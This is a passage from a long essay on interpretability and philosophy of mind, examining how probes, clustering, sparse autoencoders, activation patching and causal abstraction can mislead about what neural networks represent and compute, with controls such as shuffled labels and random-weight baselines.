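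Neither outcome would be conclusive. If unrelated answers change, the model may have no discrete state for the fact, or the editing method may have been too crude to isolate it. If they stay the same, the fact may still have no place of its own, as the bias in the hand-set network shows. A successful edit shows only that a fact can be added or removed independently of others. To find a counterpart of Clouseau's two beliefs, one would have to ask the model a question that either of two stored facts is enough to answer, and show that it used one and not the other.

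### Giving up beliefs and giving up representation

Ramsey and colleagues say that Network A stores information about the truth of its propositions, and that we can plausibly see such networks as encoding a set of propositions collectively. But they refuse to posit states with the size and content of a single sentence. Someone could accept all of this and still hold that Network A's hidden layer represents the kind of animal, or the match between subject and predicate.

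Clark expects something like this for brains, with internal representations whose contents are far removed from everyday talk. He describes simulations by Nolfi and Parisi of simple organisms searching for food on a grid. Each organism had two small networks, one of which supplied target outputs that the other learned from by backpropagation. After about 200 generations of selection and mutation, starting from random weights, the organisms learned to find food well. The learning network was useless for finding food at birth, but if the experimenters replaced its starting weights with random ones, the organism never learned. Clark concludes that if these weights contain innate knowledge, it is knowledge about such things as where the other network's weights lie, which ordinary language has no ready words for. An eliminativist about beliefs could accept representations of this kind.

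Refusing to reify any pattern at all would give up more. Anyone can calculate Network A's answer to "Cats have legs" from its 73 numbers. But the calculation does not explain why the network answered correctly about a proposition outside its training set, or whether another network with different weights would do the same. The hypothesis that the hidden layer marks whether subject and predicate match would explain the correct answers about both cats' legs and cats' scales. It also predicts that the network will reject "Dogs have gills", "Fish have fur" and "Fish have paws", none of which were in the training set, and that altering the hidden state in the right way will reverse its answers. Someone who treats all such hypotheses as mere descriptions has no reason to expect the last prediction to hold.

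That is a reason to look for representations, but it does not guarantee that there are any. In his 1994 review, Stich complained that connectionists used the word "representation" freely without explaining it. As a network trains, its activation vectors change gradually, so at what point does it begin to represent a pattern? Does it represent the pattern to a greater degree as its accuracy improves? When, if ever, does it misrepresent something? Ramsey had by then begun to suspect that the notion contributed nothing to connectionist explanations.

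## Finding structure and ruling out what the method put there

A researcher has to find a pattern in a network and show that training produced it before asking whether it is a representation. Patterns can also come from how designers coded the inputs and outputs, from random weights, or from the analysis itself, since some clustering methods return clusters for any data.

Researchers usually record activation vectors for many inputs, choose a measure of similarity between vectors, and apply a method that extracts structure. They then repeat the analysis as a control under conditions where learned structure should be missing. If the pattern still appears, training does not explain it.

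### Recording vectors and comparing them

Each of Network A's 24 possible combinations of subject and predicate gives a vector of four hidden activations. A language model gives a vector at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers have to choose a layer and a sample of text. They may also average a word's vectors over all the sentences it appears in, which makes words easier to compare but discards any information about particular contexts.

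Two common measures of similarity can rank the same vectors differently without either being wrong. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points, while cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors. The vector (1, 1) is closer to (3, 1) than to (3, 3) by Euclidean distance (2 versus 2.83). But it is more similar to (3, 3) by cosine similarity (1 versus 0.89), because (1, 1) and (3, 3) point in the same direction.

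*The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) argues that there is no single correct space in which to compare patterns of activity, just as there is no single correct way to reduce the dimensions of a data set. One can legitimately require every component to be positive or allow negative ones. Neuroscientists partly avoid the problem by measuring how similar the responses to different stimuli are within each brain, then comparing those similarities across brains. In a 2008 study that Poldrack describes, Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed the same images to humans and macaques and clustered the responses of the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area, in each species. In both species, the responses divided first by whether the image showed a living or a non-living thing. Poldrack notes that researchers using this method must still choose a measure of similarity within each species.

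A poorly chosen method can also hide structure. Neurons in brain area MT are known to respond to the direction and speed of movement, but Poldrack cites work in which standard dimensionality reduction methods did not always show this clearly.

### Hierarchical clustering

Hierarchical clustering arranges vectors in a tree. It starts with each vector in its own group, merges the two closest groups, and repeats until one group remains. The researcher needs a rule for the distance between groups, such as the average distance between their members.

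Five speech sounds are enough to show the steps. NETtalk, the text-to-speech network, had to produce each sound as a set of articulatory features, which say how a speaker makes it. Verschure, in *Connectionist explanation*, lists the codes, including these:

| Sound | Features in its code |
|---|---|
| Vowel in "Pete" | Front 1, High, Tensed |
| Vowel in "bit" | Front 1, High |
| Vowel in "lute" | Back 2, High, Tensed |
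| First sound in "pet" | Stop, Labial, Unvoiced |
| First sound in "bet" | Stop, Labial, Voiced |

The distance between two sounds is the number of features that only one of them has. The vowels of "Pete" and "bit" are 1 apart, so they merge first. The first consonants of "pet" and "bet" merge next, at 2. The vowel of "lute" is 2 from one member of the vowel group and 3 from the other, so it joins them at an average of 2.5. The two remaining groups merge at 5.67. The large gap between 2.5 and 5.67 makes the division between vowels and consonants look real.

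The method always sorts data into nested groups, so it would produce a tree even from random numbers. A tree is evidence of structure only if its gaps are larger than chance would produce, or if its groups match an independent classification better than chance would.

### NETtalk's vowels and consonants

The five-sound tree came entirely from the codes that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg gave their network, NETtalk, as correct answers. Making the tree did not involve a network, and this is the basis of Verschure's criticism of their best-known result.

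NETtalk took seven letters at a time as input and learned to pronounce the middle one. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter, punctuation mark or word boundary. Of the 26 output units, 23 represented articulatory features and 3 represented stress and syllable boundaries. Verschure reports that NETtalk was 95% correct on its training material after 50,000 words and 78% correct on new material. When Rosenberg and Sejnowski clustered the hidden activation vectors in 1987, they found two main groups, vowels and consonants. Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski later wrote that the network had developed this organization by itself, and that networks with different starting weights arrived at similar clusters.

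Verschure regrouped NETtalk's table of target codes, originally printed in alphabetical order, into vowels and consonants. Only 8 of the 24 features occur in both groups, and most of those are rare in one of them. "Unvoiced", for example, occurs in 12 consonants and one vowel. Only 4 of the 51 sounds use a feature that belongs mainly to the other group. The consonant in "logic" has an entirely vowel-like code, so Verschure says that for NETtalk it is a vowel.

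The repeated runs used different starting weights but the same codes. Their agreement therefore rules out an accident of the starting weights, but the result could still be an effect of the codes.

Verschure goes too far in claiming that the targets force the network into this clustering, because inputs with similar targets can have different hidden vectors. The second exclusive-or network described earlier gives the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) different hidden vectors, although both have the target 1. NETtalk also had something to learn, since its input codes make "a" no more similar to "e" than to "b". But its designers had already built the division it learned into the target codes. To test whether the network would make the division without those codes, one could give each sound its own output unit, retrain the network and cluster the hidden vectors again. Comparing NETtalk with an untrained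 copy would not show whether the division came from the target codes, because they affect the hidden units only through training.

### Elman's word-prediction network

Jeffrey Elman's 1990 network had a separate unit for each of its 29 words in both the input and the output. The codes of any two words therefore differed in exactly two places, so the codes did not group the words. The network read 10,000 sentences of two or three words, one word at a time, and learned to predict the next word. It had 150 hidden units and 150 context units, which fed the previous hidden activations back in so that earlier words could affect the prediction.

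Elman averaged each word's hidden vectors over all its contexts and clustered the 29 averages into a tree. The tree first separated verbs from nouns, then animate nouns from inanimate ones, with smaller groups such as humans and animals below that.

The codes contain none of these categories, so the categories must have come from the order of the words. Elman generated the sentences from templates with slots for particular classes of word, so his categories entered through the training text. This is less serious than the problem with NETtalk, because natural language has such regularities too, and a network that detects them has learned something about its input.

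It is less clear how much of the grouping came from training. Context units pass on traces of earlier words even when all the weights are random. A word's average hidden vector therefore partly reflects which words tend to precede it, so words of the same class could be close together before the network has learned anything. Comparing the tree with one from an untrained copy of the network would show how much training added.

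### Checking Network A's input codes

Ramsey and colleagues published the input codes for Network A, so we can check them before looking at any hidden unit. The codes for the three subjects are 11000011 for dogs, 11001100 for cats and 11110000 for fish. Any two of them differ in exactly four places. If the trained hidden layer puts dogs and cats close together and fish further away, that grouping cannot come from the distances between the subject codes.

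The grouping of dogs and cats could still come from luck. Each code turns on the first two units plus one pair of its own, so the three codes are interchangeable. In a network with random weights, dogs and cats will therefore be the closest pair one time in three, so a single trained network that groups them is weak evidence of learning. If ten networks trained from different starting weights all grouped them, luck would be a poor explanation, because it would produce that result only one time in 59,049.

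The comparison also has to use the same predicates for every subject. If we averaged over the sixteen training propositions instead, the average inputs for dogs, cats and fish would not be equally far apart, because these subjects occur there with different predicates. The squared distances are 4.04 between dogs and fish, 4.33 between dogs and cats, and 4.40 between cats and fish. This bias is small and works against the expected grouping, but another training set might have favoured that grouping.

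The predicate codes have a more serious problem. Their first two units are always off for the seven predicates in Network A's training set, and the other six units go on and off in pairs:

| Predicate | Units 3 and 4 | Units 5 and 6 | Units 7 and 8 | Units on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | off | on | on | 4 |
| paws | on | off | on | 4 |
| legs | on | on | off | 4 |
| fleas | on | on | on | 6 |
| scales | on | off | off | 2 |
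| fins | off | on | off | 2 |
| gills | off | off | on | 2 |

The mammal predicates activate more units than the fish predicates, so a hidden layer that separates mammals from fish may only be reflecting this difference in number.

Clustering the codes would not reveal this. The code for "scales" differs from those for "paws" and "legs" in two places, but from those for "fins" and "gills" in four, so clustering by distance would group "scales" with "paws" and "legs". Mammal and fish predicates differ along a direction, the sum of the units, which a method based on distances can miss.

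The count could be recovered even from an untrained network. If the subject is held fixed, each active pair adds a fixed amount to the weighted sum of each of the four hidden units, so each pair contributes a list of four numbers. With random weights, these three lists will almost certainly be linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), so some weighted combination of the four sums equals the number of active pairs, apart from a constant. The activation function distorts this a little, but not much if the starting weights are small. Finding the division in the trained Network A would therefore show nothing about what it had learned. A better test would assign the seven codes to the seven predicates at random, retrain the network, and see whether the grouping follows the predicates or the codes.

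### Probes and shuffled labels

A probe tests for a property that the researcher chooses in advance. For a linear probe, the researcher labels a set of activation vectors, for example as coming from mammal or fish predicates, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

is close to 1 for vectors x with one label and close to 0 for the others. The researcher then measures how often the probe is right about vectors that played no part in the fitting. The method assumes that the labels capture a property worth looking for, and that if the network encodes it, it does so along a single direction in state space.

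Probes with hidden units of their own can find more complicated patterns, but they may compute something that the network has not. For example, a linear probe cannot determine from the two input bits of exclusive-or whether they differ, for the same reason that a single unit could not compute it, but a probe with two hidden units can. If a researcher applied such a probe to a layer that merely copies the input, the probe would succeed, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the layer marks whether the bits differ.

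Even a linear probe is flexible when there are few examples and many dimensions. Network A has seven predicates, each with a hidden vector of four numbers. There are 128 ways to sort the seven vectors under two labels. If the vectors are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment, a linear probe can fit 114 of these labellings perfectly. So a perfect fit on all seven predicates would be very weak evidence of structure.

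The shuffled-label control measures how well a probe can fit arbitrary labels. The researcher assigns the labels to the vectors at random, fits the probe again, and compares the scores. A probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than guessing on new vectors. The same control works for clustering. If a tree divides the seven predicates into groups of four and three, randomly assigned mammal and fish labels will match those groups 1 time in 35.

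A stricter version gives each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can often learn to predict these labels in new sentences, because activation vectors contain information about which word is present. If a probe for a grammatical property is no more accurate than a probe for these arbitrary labels, it may only have memorized a label for each word.

Shuffling labels does not detect a property that merely accompanies the intended one. Poldrack's example is a brain region that responds strongly to faces. Other researchers suggested that the region processes any kind of object a person is an expert on, and found that it also became active when car experts looked at cars. Since nearly everyone is an expert on faces, being a face and being an object of expertise usually go together. Statistical models can estimate what each property contributes separately,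 but Poldrack points out that this only works for properties the researcher thought to include.

Network A's output unit is already a linear probe. It takes a weighted sum of the hidden activations and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and it classifies all sixteen training propositions correctly. So we know without any experiment that the hidden layer encodes their truth along a direction. The true propositions are exactly those whose subject and predicate match, so a probe for matching will also succeed on them, even if the network learned something more piecemeal. To distinguish these possibilities, we would have to test the probe on the five combinations of the seven predicates that were left out of training.

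### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find what someone looks for. A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without labels. It is a small network trained to reproduce activation vectors from another network, and it first rewrites each vector as a list z of numbers that are mostly zero:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m + b_dec

Here x is the original vector and x̂ the reconstruction. The encoder, W_enc, determines which entries of z become active. The decoder consists of the dictionary features, which are the directions d_1 to d_m. In the standard version, training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z_1| + … + |z_m|), averaged over the data. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes large activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Some newer versions instead fix how many features may be active.

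Researchers then look at the text that activates each feature most strongly and describe what the examples have in common. Language models now do most of this work. One model writes a description, and a model given only that description predicts which other passages will activate the feature. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's automated interpretability score.

The method rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions, that each feature has its own direction, and that only a few are active at once. Among dictionaries that reconstruct the layer's activations equally well, the method favours the one with the lowest penalty. Suppose that two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both active, giving the vector (1, 1). The penalty is 2λ if the vector is written with these two directions, but only 1.41λ if it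 is written with a single diagonal direction of length 1. If two independent features occur together often enough, the autoencoder may therefore learn a direction for their combination. So a good reconstruction does not show that the dictionary features are the network's own units.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 100-dimensional vectors, each combining about 20 of 3,200 random feature directions, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and level of sparsity. They counted a true direction as found if its cosine similarity with a learned direction exceeded 0.8. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. One of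 these three found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, which allows a fixed number of active features for each vector, found 99.9%.

In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. The best type found 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The artificial features occur independently of each other, unlike those of real text, and Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic data to make the task harder. Their experiment shows that a dictionary can reconstruct vectors fairly well without containing most of the directions that produced them.

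### Networks with random weights

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, but a researcher can compare the model with a version that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using Pythia transformer language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

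They trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each model. The first was the ordinary trained model, and the second was the same model before training. The third and fourth had trained weights replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but the fourth kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that encode each token at the input. The fifth was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so the same token had a different input vector each time it occurred.

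Heap and colleagues scored the descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the trained version and the versions with random weights got overlapping scores, while the version that received noise scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random weights was larger in the smallest models. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much data gave similar results in the cases they checked.

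The noise condition matters most for interpreting this. If autoencoders simply invented meaningful features, they should have done so there too. What the features of random networks pick up is structure in the text. In a random network, a word still has the same embedding every time it occurs, and random weights pass this on. Heap and colleagues show why for a single layer without an activation function. If the input is x = Dz + noise, where z lists a few active features and D holds their directions, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

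Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

This is again a sum of a few active features with new directions. They also found signs that random networks with activation functions make their inputs sparser, but did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

The features of trained and random networks do differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In random networks, features at every depth tended to respond to one or a few tokens, such as "trainers" or "papers". In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many different words while still fitting their descriptions well. An average score doesn't show this difference, because a feature that detects one word is easy to describe and so also scores well.

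In earlier comparisons, Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that trained one-layer transformers scored clearly higher on interpretability than random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders recovered much more of the structure of chess games from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its meaningful units already occur sparsely in the input. They argue that a high average score does not show that autoencoders have found anything extra in trained models, though they do not rule it out.

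### Dictionaries with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomized the network, while Korznikov and colleagues kept a trained network and randomized parts of the autoencoder. Most of their experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model whose layers have 2,304 dimensions, and an autoencoder with 73,728 features.

They compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds. A frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions throughout training. A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature stay random, and the autoencoder learns only the thresholds and the decoder's directions. The table gives the results for one type of autoencoder at layer 12, averaged over three runs.

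| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Accuracy of a probe on one feature | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The researchers train a linear probe on a single feature, the one whose average activation differs most between examples with and without some property, such as positive sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing transfers feature activations from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The score is high if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. On interpretability, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained autoencoder 0.90.

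Full training improves an autoencoder's scores, but a surprisingly large part of each score remains without it. Korznikov and colleagues say that the restricted versions match the fully trained ones, but over three layers of two models, they found full training significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. In the probing test, the frozen encoder still keeps more than half of the fully trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing, although random weights determine what its features respond to.

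The soft-frozen decoder is also a weaker control than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with a true feature perpendicular to that starting direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so reaching 0.6 would be substantial learning. However, when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which allows at most 0.31 with such a feature, probing accuracy fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

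These results cast more doubt on the scores than on the method. Korznikov and colleagues call them a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and propose that new designs should have to clearly beat such baselines. The model itself was trained, and its activation vectors still contain information about sentiment or programming languages that even a random direction can partly pick up. With 73,728 directions to choose from, some will do so fairly well. A good score therefore doesn't show that the chosen directions are part of the model's own structure.

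### What a positive result licenses

A probe that succeeds on new examples shows that a layer contains information about a property and that this kind of probe can extract it. This is true even of a random network whose features pick out single words. Controls provide evidence about where the pattern came from. If the result disappears with untrained weights but survives a change in the designers' codes, training on the data probably produced the pattern.

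Neither finding shows that the rest of the network uses the pattern. In the second exclusive-or network, when the bits differ, subtracting one hidden unit's activation from the other's gives 1 or −1, depending on which bit is on, so a linear probe can identify that bit from the hidden layer without error. But the output unit adds the two activations, so its answer is the same either way.

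## Showing that the network computes with the structure

We can tell from the output weights of the second exclusive-or network that it ignores which bit was on, but a language model has far too many weights to check this way. Researchers instead change part of the model's internal state and watch the output. If that part carries information that the model uses, the output should change in the way the information implies.

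### Ablation, steering and interchange

Ablation removes part of the state, usually by setting some activations to zero. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activation vector. An interchange intervention, often called activation patching, uses two inputs, a base and a donor. The researcher runs the network on the base, replaces part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on the donor, and lets the network finish its computation.

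In the second exclusive-or network, the input (1, 0) produces the hidden vector (1, 0). If we replace the difference between the two hidden activations with its value for the input (0, 1) and keep their sum fixed, the vector becomes (0, 1). The output is still 1, so the network does not use the difference. If we instead replace the sum with its value for the input (0, 0) and keep the difference fixed, the vector becomes (0.5, −0.5) and the output changes to 0, so the network does use the sum. But no input produces the vector (0.5, −0.5), so an experiment that creates such a state partly measures how the network behaves outside its normal operation.

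Ablation has this weakness because zero may be an unusual value for a unit. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected twelve neurons in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the margin between the scores of the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions hardly changed the margin. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so the ablation had removed a constant signal that the model depended on, not information about a particular city.

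Steering can mislead in the opposite way. Adding a large enough amount to both hidden activations of the second exclusive-or network makes it output 1 for any input. This shows that the sum controls the output, but we would get the same result even if the input bits did not affect the sum. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by taking the new value from a real input, so they test both what determines the state and what the state affects.

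Interventions can still produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Yavuz also used two-step questions, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris. Patching twelve neurons with their activations from the first step alone moved the preferred answer from "Paris" to "France", and similar changes occurred in 28 of 32 cases across three models. But patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question also typically removed 85 to 92% of the right answer's margin, so part of the effect was general disruption. To distinguish disruption from the network's use of the structure, a researcher needs a hypothesis that predicts the output for many different activation swaps, including swaps that should change nothing.

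### Causal abstraction

An algorithm can supply these predictions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model consists of variables and a rule for calculating each variable from others. An intervention overrides a rule, for example by holding a variable at a fixed value. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same results as interventions on the matching parts of the network.

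More exactly, let L be the network and H the algorithm. A function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a function ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention i that ω covers, the definition requires

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where Run gives the values of all the variables once the calculation has finished. We can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and we must end up in the same place.

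*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation doesn't specify where the network keeps each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable of the algorithm its own separate group of network variables, and may leave some network variables unassigned. Each group has its own function, which computes the value of the matching variable from the group's activations.

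### Hierarchical equality

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983 to study abstract thought. The input is two pairs of objects, a and b, then c and d. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether a = b, then whether c = d, and compares the two results.

On the input A, A, B, C, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "no". The answer for the donor A, B, C, C is also "no". Replacing the first equality in the original input with its value on the donor makes both equalities false, so the algorithm predicts "yes". Since both inputs have the answer "no" on their own, a network cannot pass this test by ignoring the exchange or copying the donor's answer.

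We can try the exchange on three small networks that all do the task correctly. The first is adapted from a hand-built example by Geiger and colleagues. It codes the letters A, B and C as 1, 2 and 3, and its first layer has four units:

max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), max(0, c − d), max(0, d − c)

The first two units correspond to the first equality and are both zero exactly when a and b match. Let p be the sum of the first two units and q the sum of the last two. Later layers calculate |p − q| − 0.99(p + q), and the network answers "no" if the result is positive.

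The second network also comes from the same paper. One of its internal variables records whether the first pair matches. The other holds the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. A probe could read perfectly from this network whether the first pair matches, but the output doesn't depend on the variable that records this.

The third network stores the two equalities as numbers, s1 and s2, each of which is 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. It spreads them over two units, with the first holding s1 − s2 and the second holding s1 + s2. It outputs "yes" if the second unit's value is further from zero than the first's.

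| Network | State on A, A, B, C | State on A, B, C, C | Part exchanged | State afterwards | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | first two units | (0, 1, 0, 1) | yes |
| Second | (match, no) | (no match, no) | first variable | (no match, no) | no |
| Third | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | first unit | (−2, 0) | no |
| Third | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | second unit | (2, 0) | no |
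| Third | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | s1, half the sum of the units | (0, −2) | yes |

The first network passes this exchange and every other one with these letters, while the second fails. The third fails if we exchange whole units, because each unit mixes the two equalities. It passes if we first rotate the axes of its state space by 45 degrees, so that one axis measures s1 and the other s2.

Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on this task resembles the third one. Earlier work had found no groups of units in it that could serve as the algorithm's variables, but rotating a hidden layer revealed the variables. Researchers don't know the right rotation in advance, so distributed alignment search, a method published in 2024, finds it by gradient descent. It adjusts the rotation until the network's answers after many exchanges agree with the algorithm's predictions. The usual score is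 interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of new exchanges in which the two agree.

### Any algorithm in any network

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, a function that matches parts of the network's state to variables of the algorithm. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation. If we allow other maps, the second network also passes.

That network never calculates the second equality separately, but we can recover it from the first equality and the answer. The second pair matches exactly when the first pair matches and the answer is "yes", or the first pair doesn't match and the answer is "no". So we can translate the state (match, no) into "first equal, second unequal". We then replace the first equality with "unequal" and translate back, which gives (no match, yes), and the output changes to "yes" as predicted. The same procedure works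 for every exchange. But we compared the two equalities in our translation, and the network still doesn't use the variable we claimed to find in it.

No rotation could do this. Suppose the answer is "yes" when some score is positive. Take one input on which both pairs match and another on which neither does, so that both answers are "yes". Replacing the first equality in either input with the other input's should turn the answer to "no", so it must lower the score in both cases. With a linear map, the exchange adds to the score a fixed weighted sum of the differences between the donor's state and the base's. Swapping base and donor reverses the sign of this amount, so the exchange can lower the score in only one of the two cases.

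Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of the problem. If alignment maps can be any reversible functions, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
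- For every possible output, each layer has some state that would produce it.
- The network is large enough, and its steps suitably ordered, to give each of the algorithm's variables a place.
- The network does the task correctly.

The second and third conditions make such a map possible. Each state belongs to only one input, so the map can in effect identify the input and look up the value of any variable the algorithm uses. Every output also has some state that leads to it, so the map can always produce a new state that gives the predicted answer. Sutter and colleagues describe the maps in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

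Their experiments show that researchers can sometimes find such maps in practice, too. On hierarchical equality, a flexible map trained on a small network with random weights reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy. Pythia language models with random weights cannot correctly continue text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana", yet flexible maps aligned them perfectly with an algorithm that can. These networks violate the fifth condition, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The map must have supplied the ability that the network lacked, much as a probe with hidden units can compute exclusive-or from a layer that only copies its input.

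The score stayed near 50% with every type of map for one algorithm, which copies the first object and then calculates the answer in a single step. Further tests suggested that the trained maps were too limited, since the hidden layers did contain the first object. A map that exists in principle can therefore be hard to learn.

The theorem revives an old dispute in the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that computation becomes trivial if it is defined too simply. If an object implements a program whenever we can match its successive states to the program's, then a rock warming in the sun implements almost any program, since we can label each of its states in turn with a state of the program. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the object's parts must correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the same way, including in circumstances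 that did not occur. Labelling the states the rock happened to pass through does not meet this requirement.

Geiger and colleagues regard the new result as a stronger triviality argument because its maps satisfy causal requirements of the kind Chalmers proposed. A rock still doesn't qualify, since it doesn't do the task. But for networks that do the task, the requirements no longer determine which algorithm a network implements.

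They accept the conclusion but deny that it matters much. Even a contrived map gives real control, because it specifies what to change inside the network to get each result the algorithm predicts. They therefore keep the permissive definition of implementation, but add that many true claims of implementation explain very little. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried, or after further training. This position is coherent, but if every successful network implements every suitable algorithm, saying that a network implements hierarchical equality step by step is uninformative unless we also say which maps we allowed.

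### How many explanations fit one network

Even restricting the maps might leave more than one answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three units each. In it they found 85 circuits, meaning subsets of the units and connections that still give every correct answer when everything else is removed. They then asked which logic gate, such as "and" or "or", each unit in a circuit might be computing. On average, 536 assignments were consistent with a circuit's activations.

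They also started from just two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' variables to sets of units with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. The two descriptions of the first exclusive-or network given earlier, "either but not both" and "exactly one", are a simple example of more than one description fitting the same network.

As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to four gates. The reduction fits the plausible view that there were so many interpretations because a task with two bits of input offers few opportunities to tell them apart. It doesn't prove that large models have less of this problem, and Méloux and colleagues say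 that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale has to show why.

The test for circuits is also weak, since it compares only outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network copies its input bit X to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is on. If we keep only A and fix B at 0, the output is still right for both inputs, and the same is true if we keep only B and fix A at 0. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two have the same size and structure. But if we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A. Together, the two interventions leave the correct description, which includes both paths. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions would distinguish the candidate circuits.

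This kind of redundancy occurs in language models. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching twelve neurons changed the preferred answer, Yavuz found two non-overlapping subsets that each had the same effect. Whichever subset a researcher found first would have looked like the only circuit.

The competing explanations so far concern a single network, but separately trained networks can also do the same task in different ways. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks trained to track whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even. All were 100% accurate. The researchers measured how often exchanging each possible set of hidden units had the predicted effect. The smallest set with a success rate above 90% had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a stronger case, in which small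 changes to training led networks to learn different algorithms for addition on a clock face.

Such differences are compatible with each network having a definite mechanism, but they mean that we can't infer the mechanism from the network's behaviour. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, criticise this kind of inference in neuroscience. Very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so a model that matches human responses or brain activity does not necessarily work as people do.

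In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that each network nevertheless has one ideal explanation, which describes its computations over the representations it has learned. On their view, a faithful explanation has to match the network's internal states layer by layer as well as its outputs. This excludes many of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues counted. But an algorithm's states are values such as "equal" and "unequal", while a network's are lists of numbers. We need an alignment map to say that they match, so we again have to decide which maps to allow.

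Uniqueness may also be unnecessary. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats all the circuits that share an interpretation as one implementation. This is reasonable when the candidates differ only in where they place the same algorithm, but it doesn't help when they describe different algorithms, because those can lead to different predictions about new inputs or interventions.

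### Reasons for restricting the map

A researcher could always rule out an unwanted result by declaring its map illegitimate. A restriction on maps is therefore more convincing if the reason for it doesn't depend on which algorithm the researcher hopes to find.

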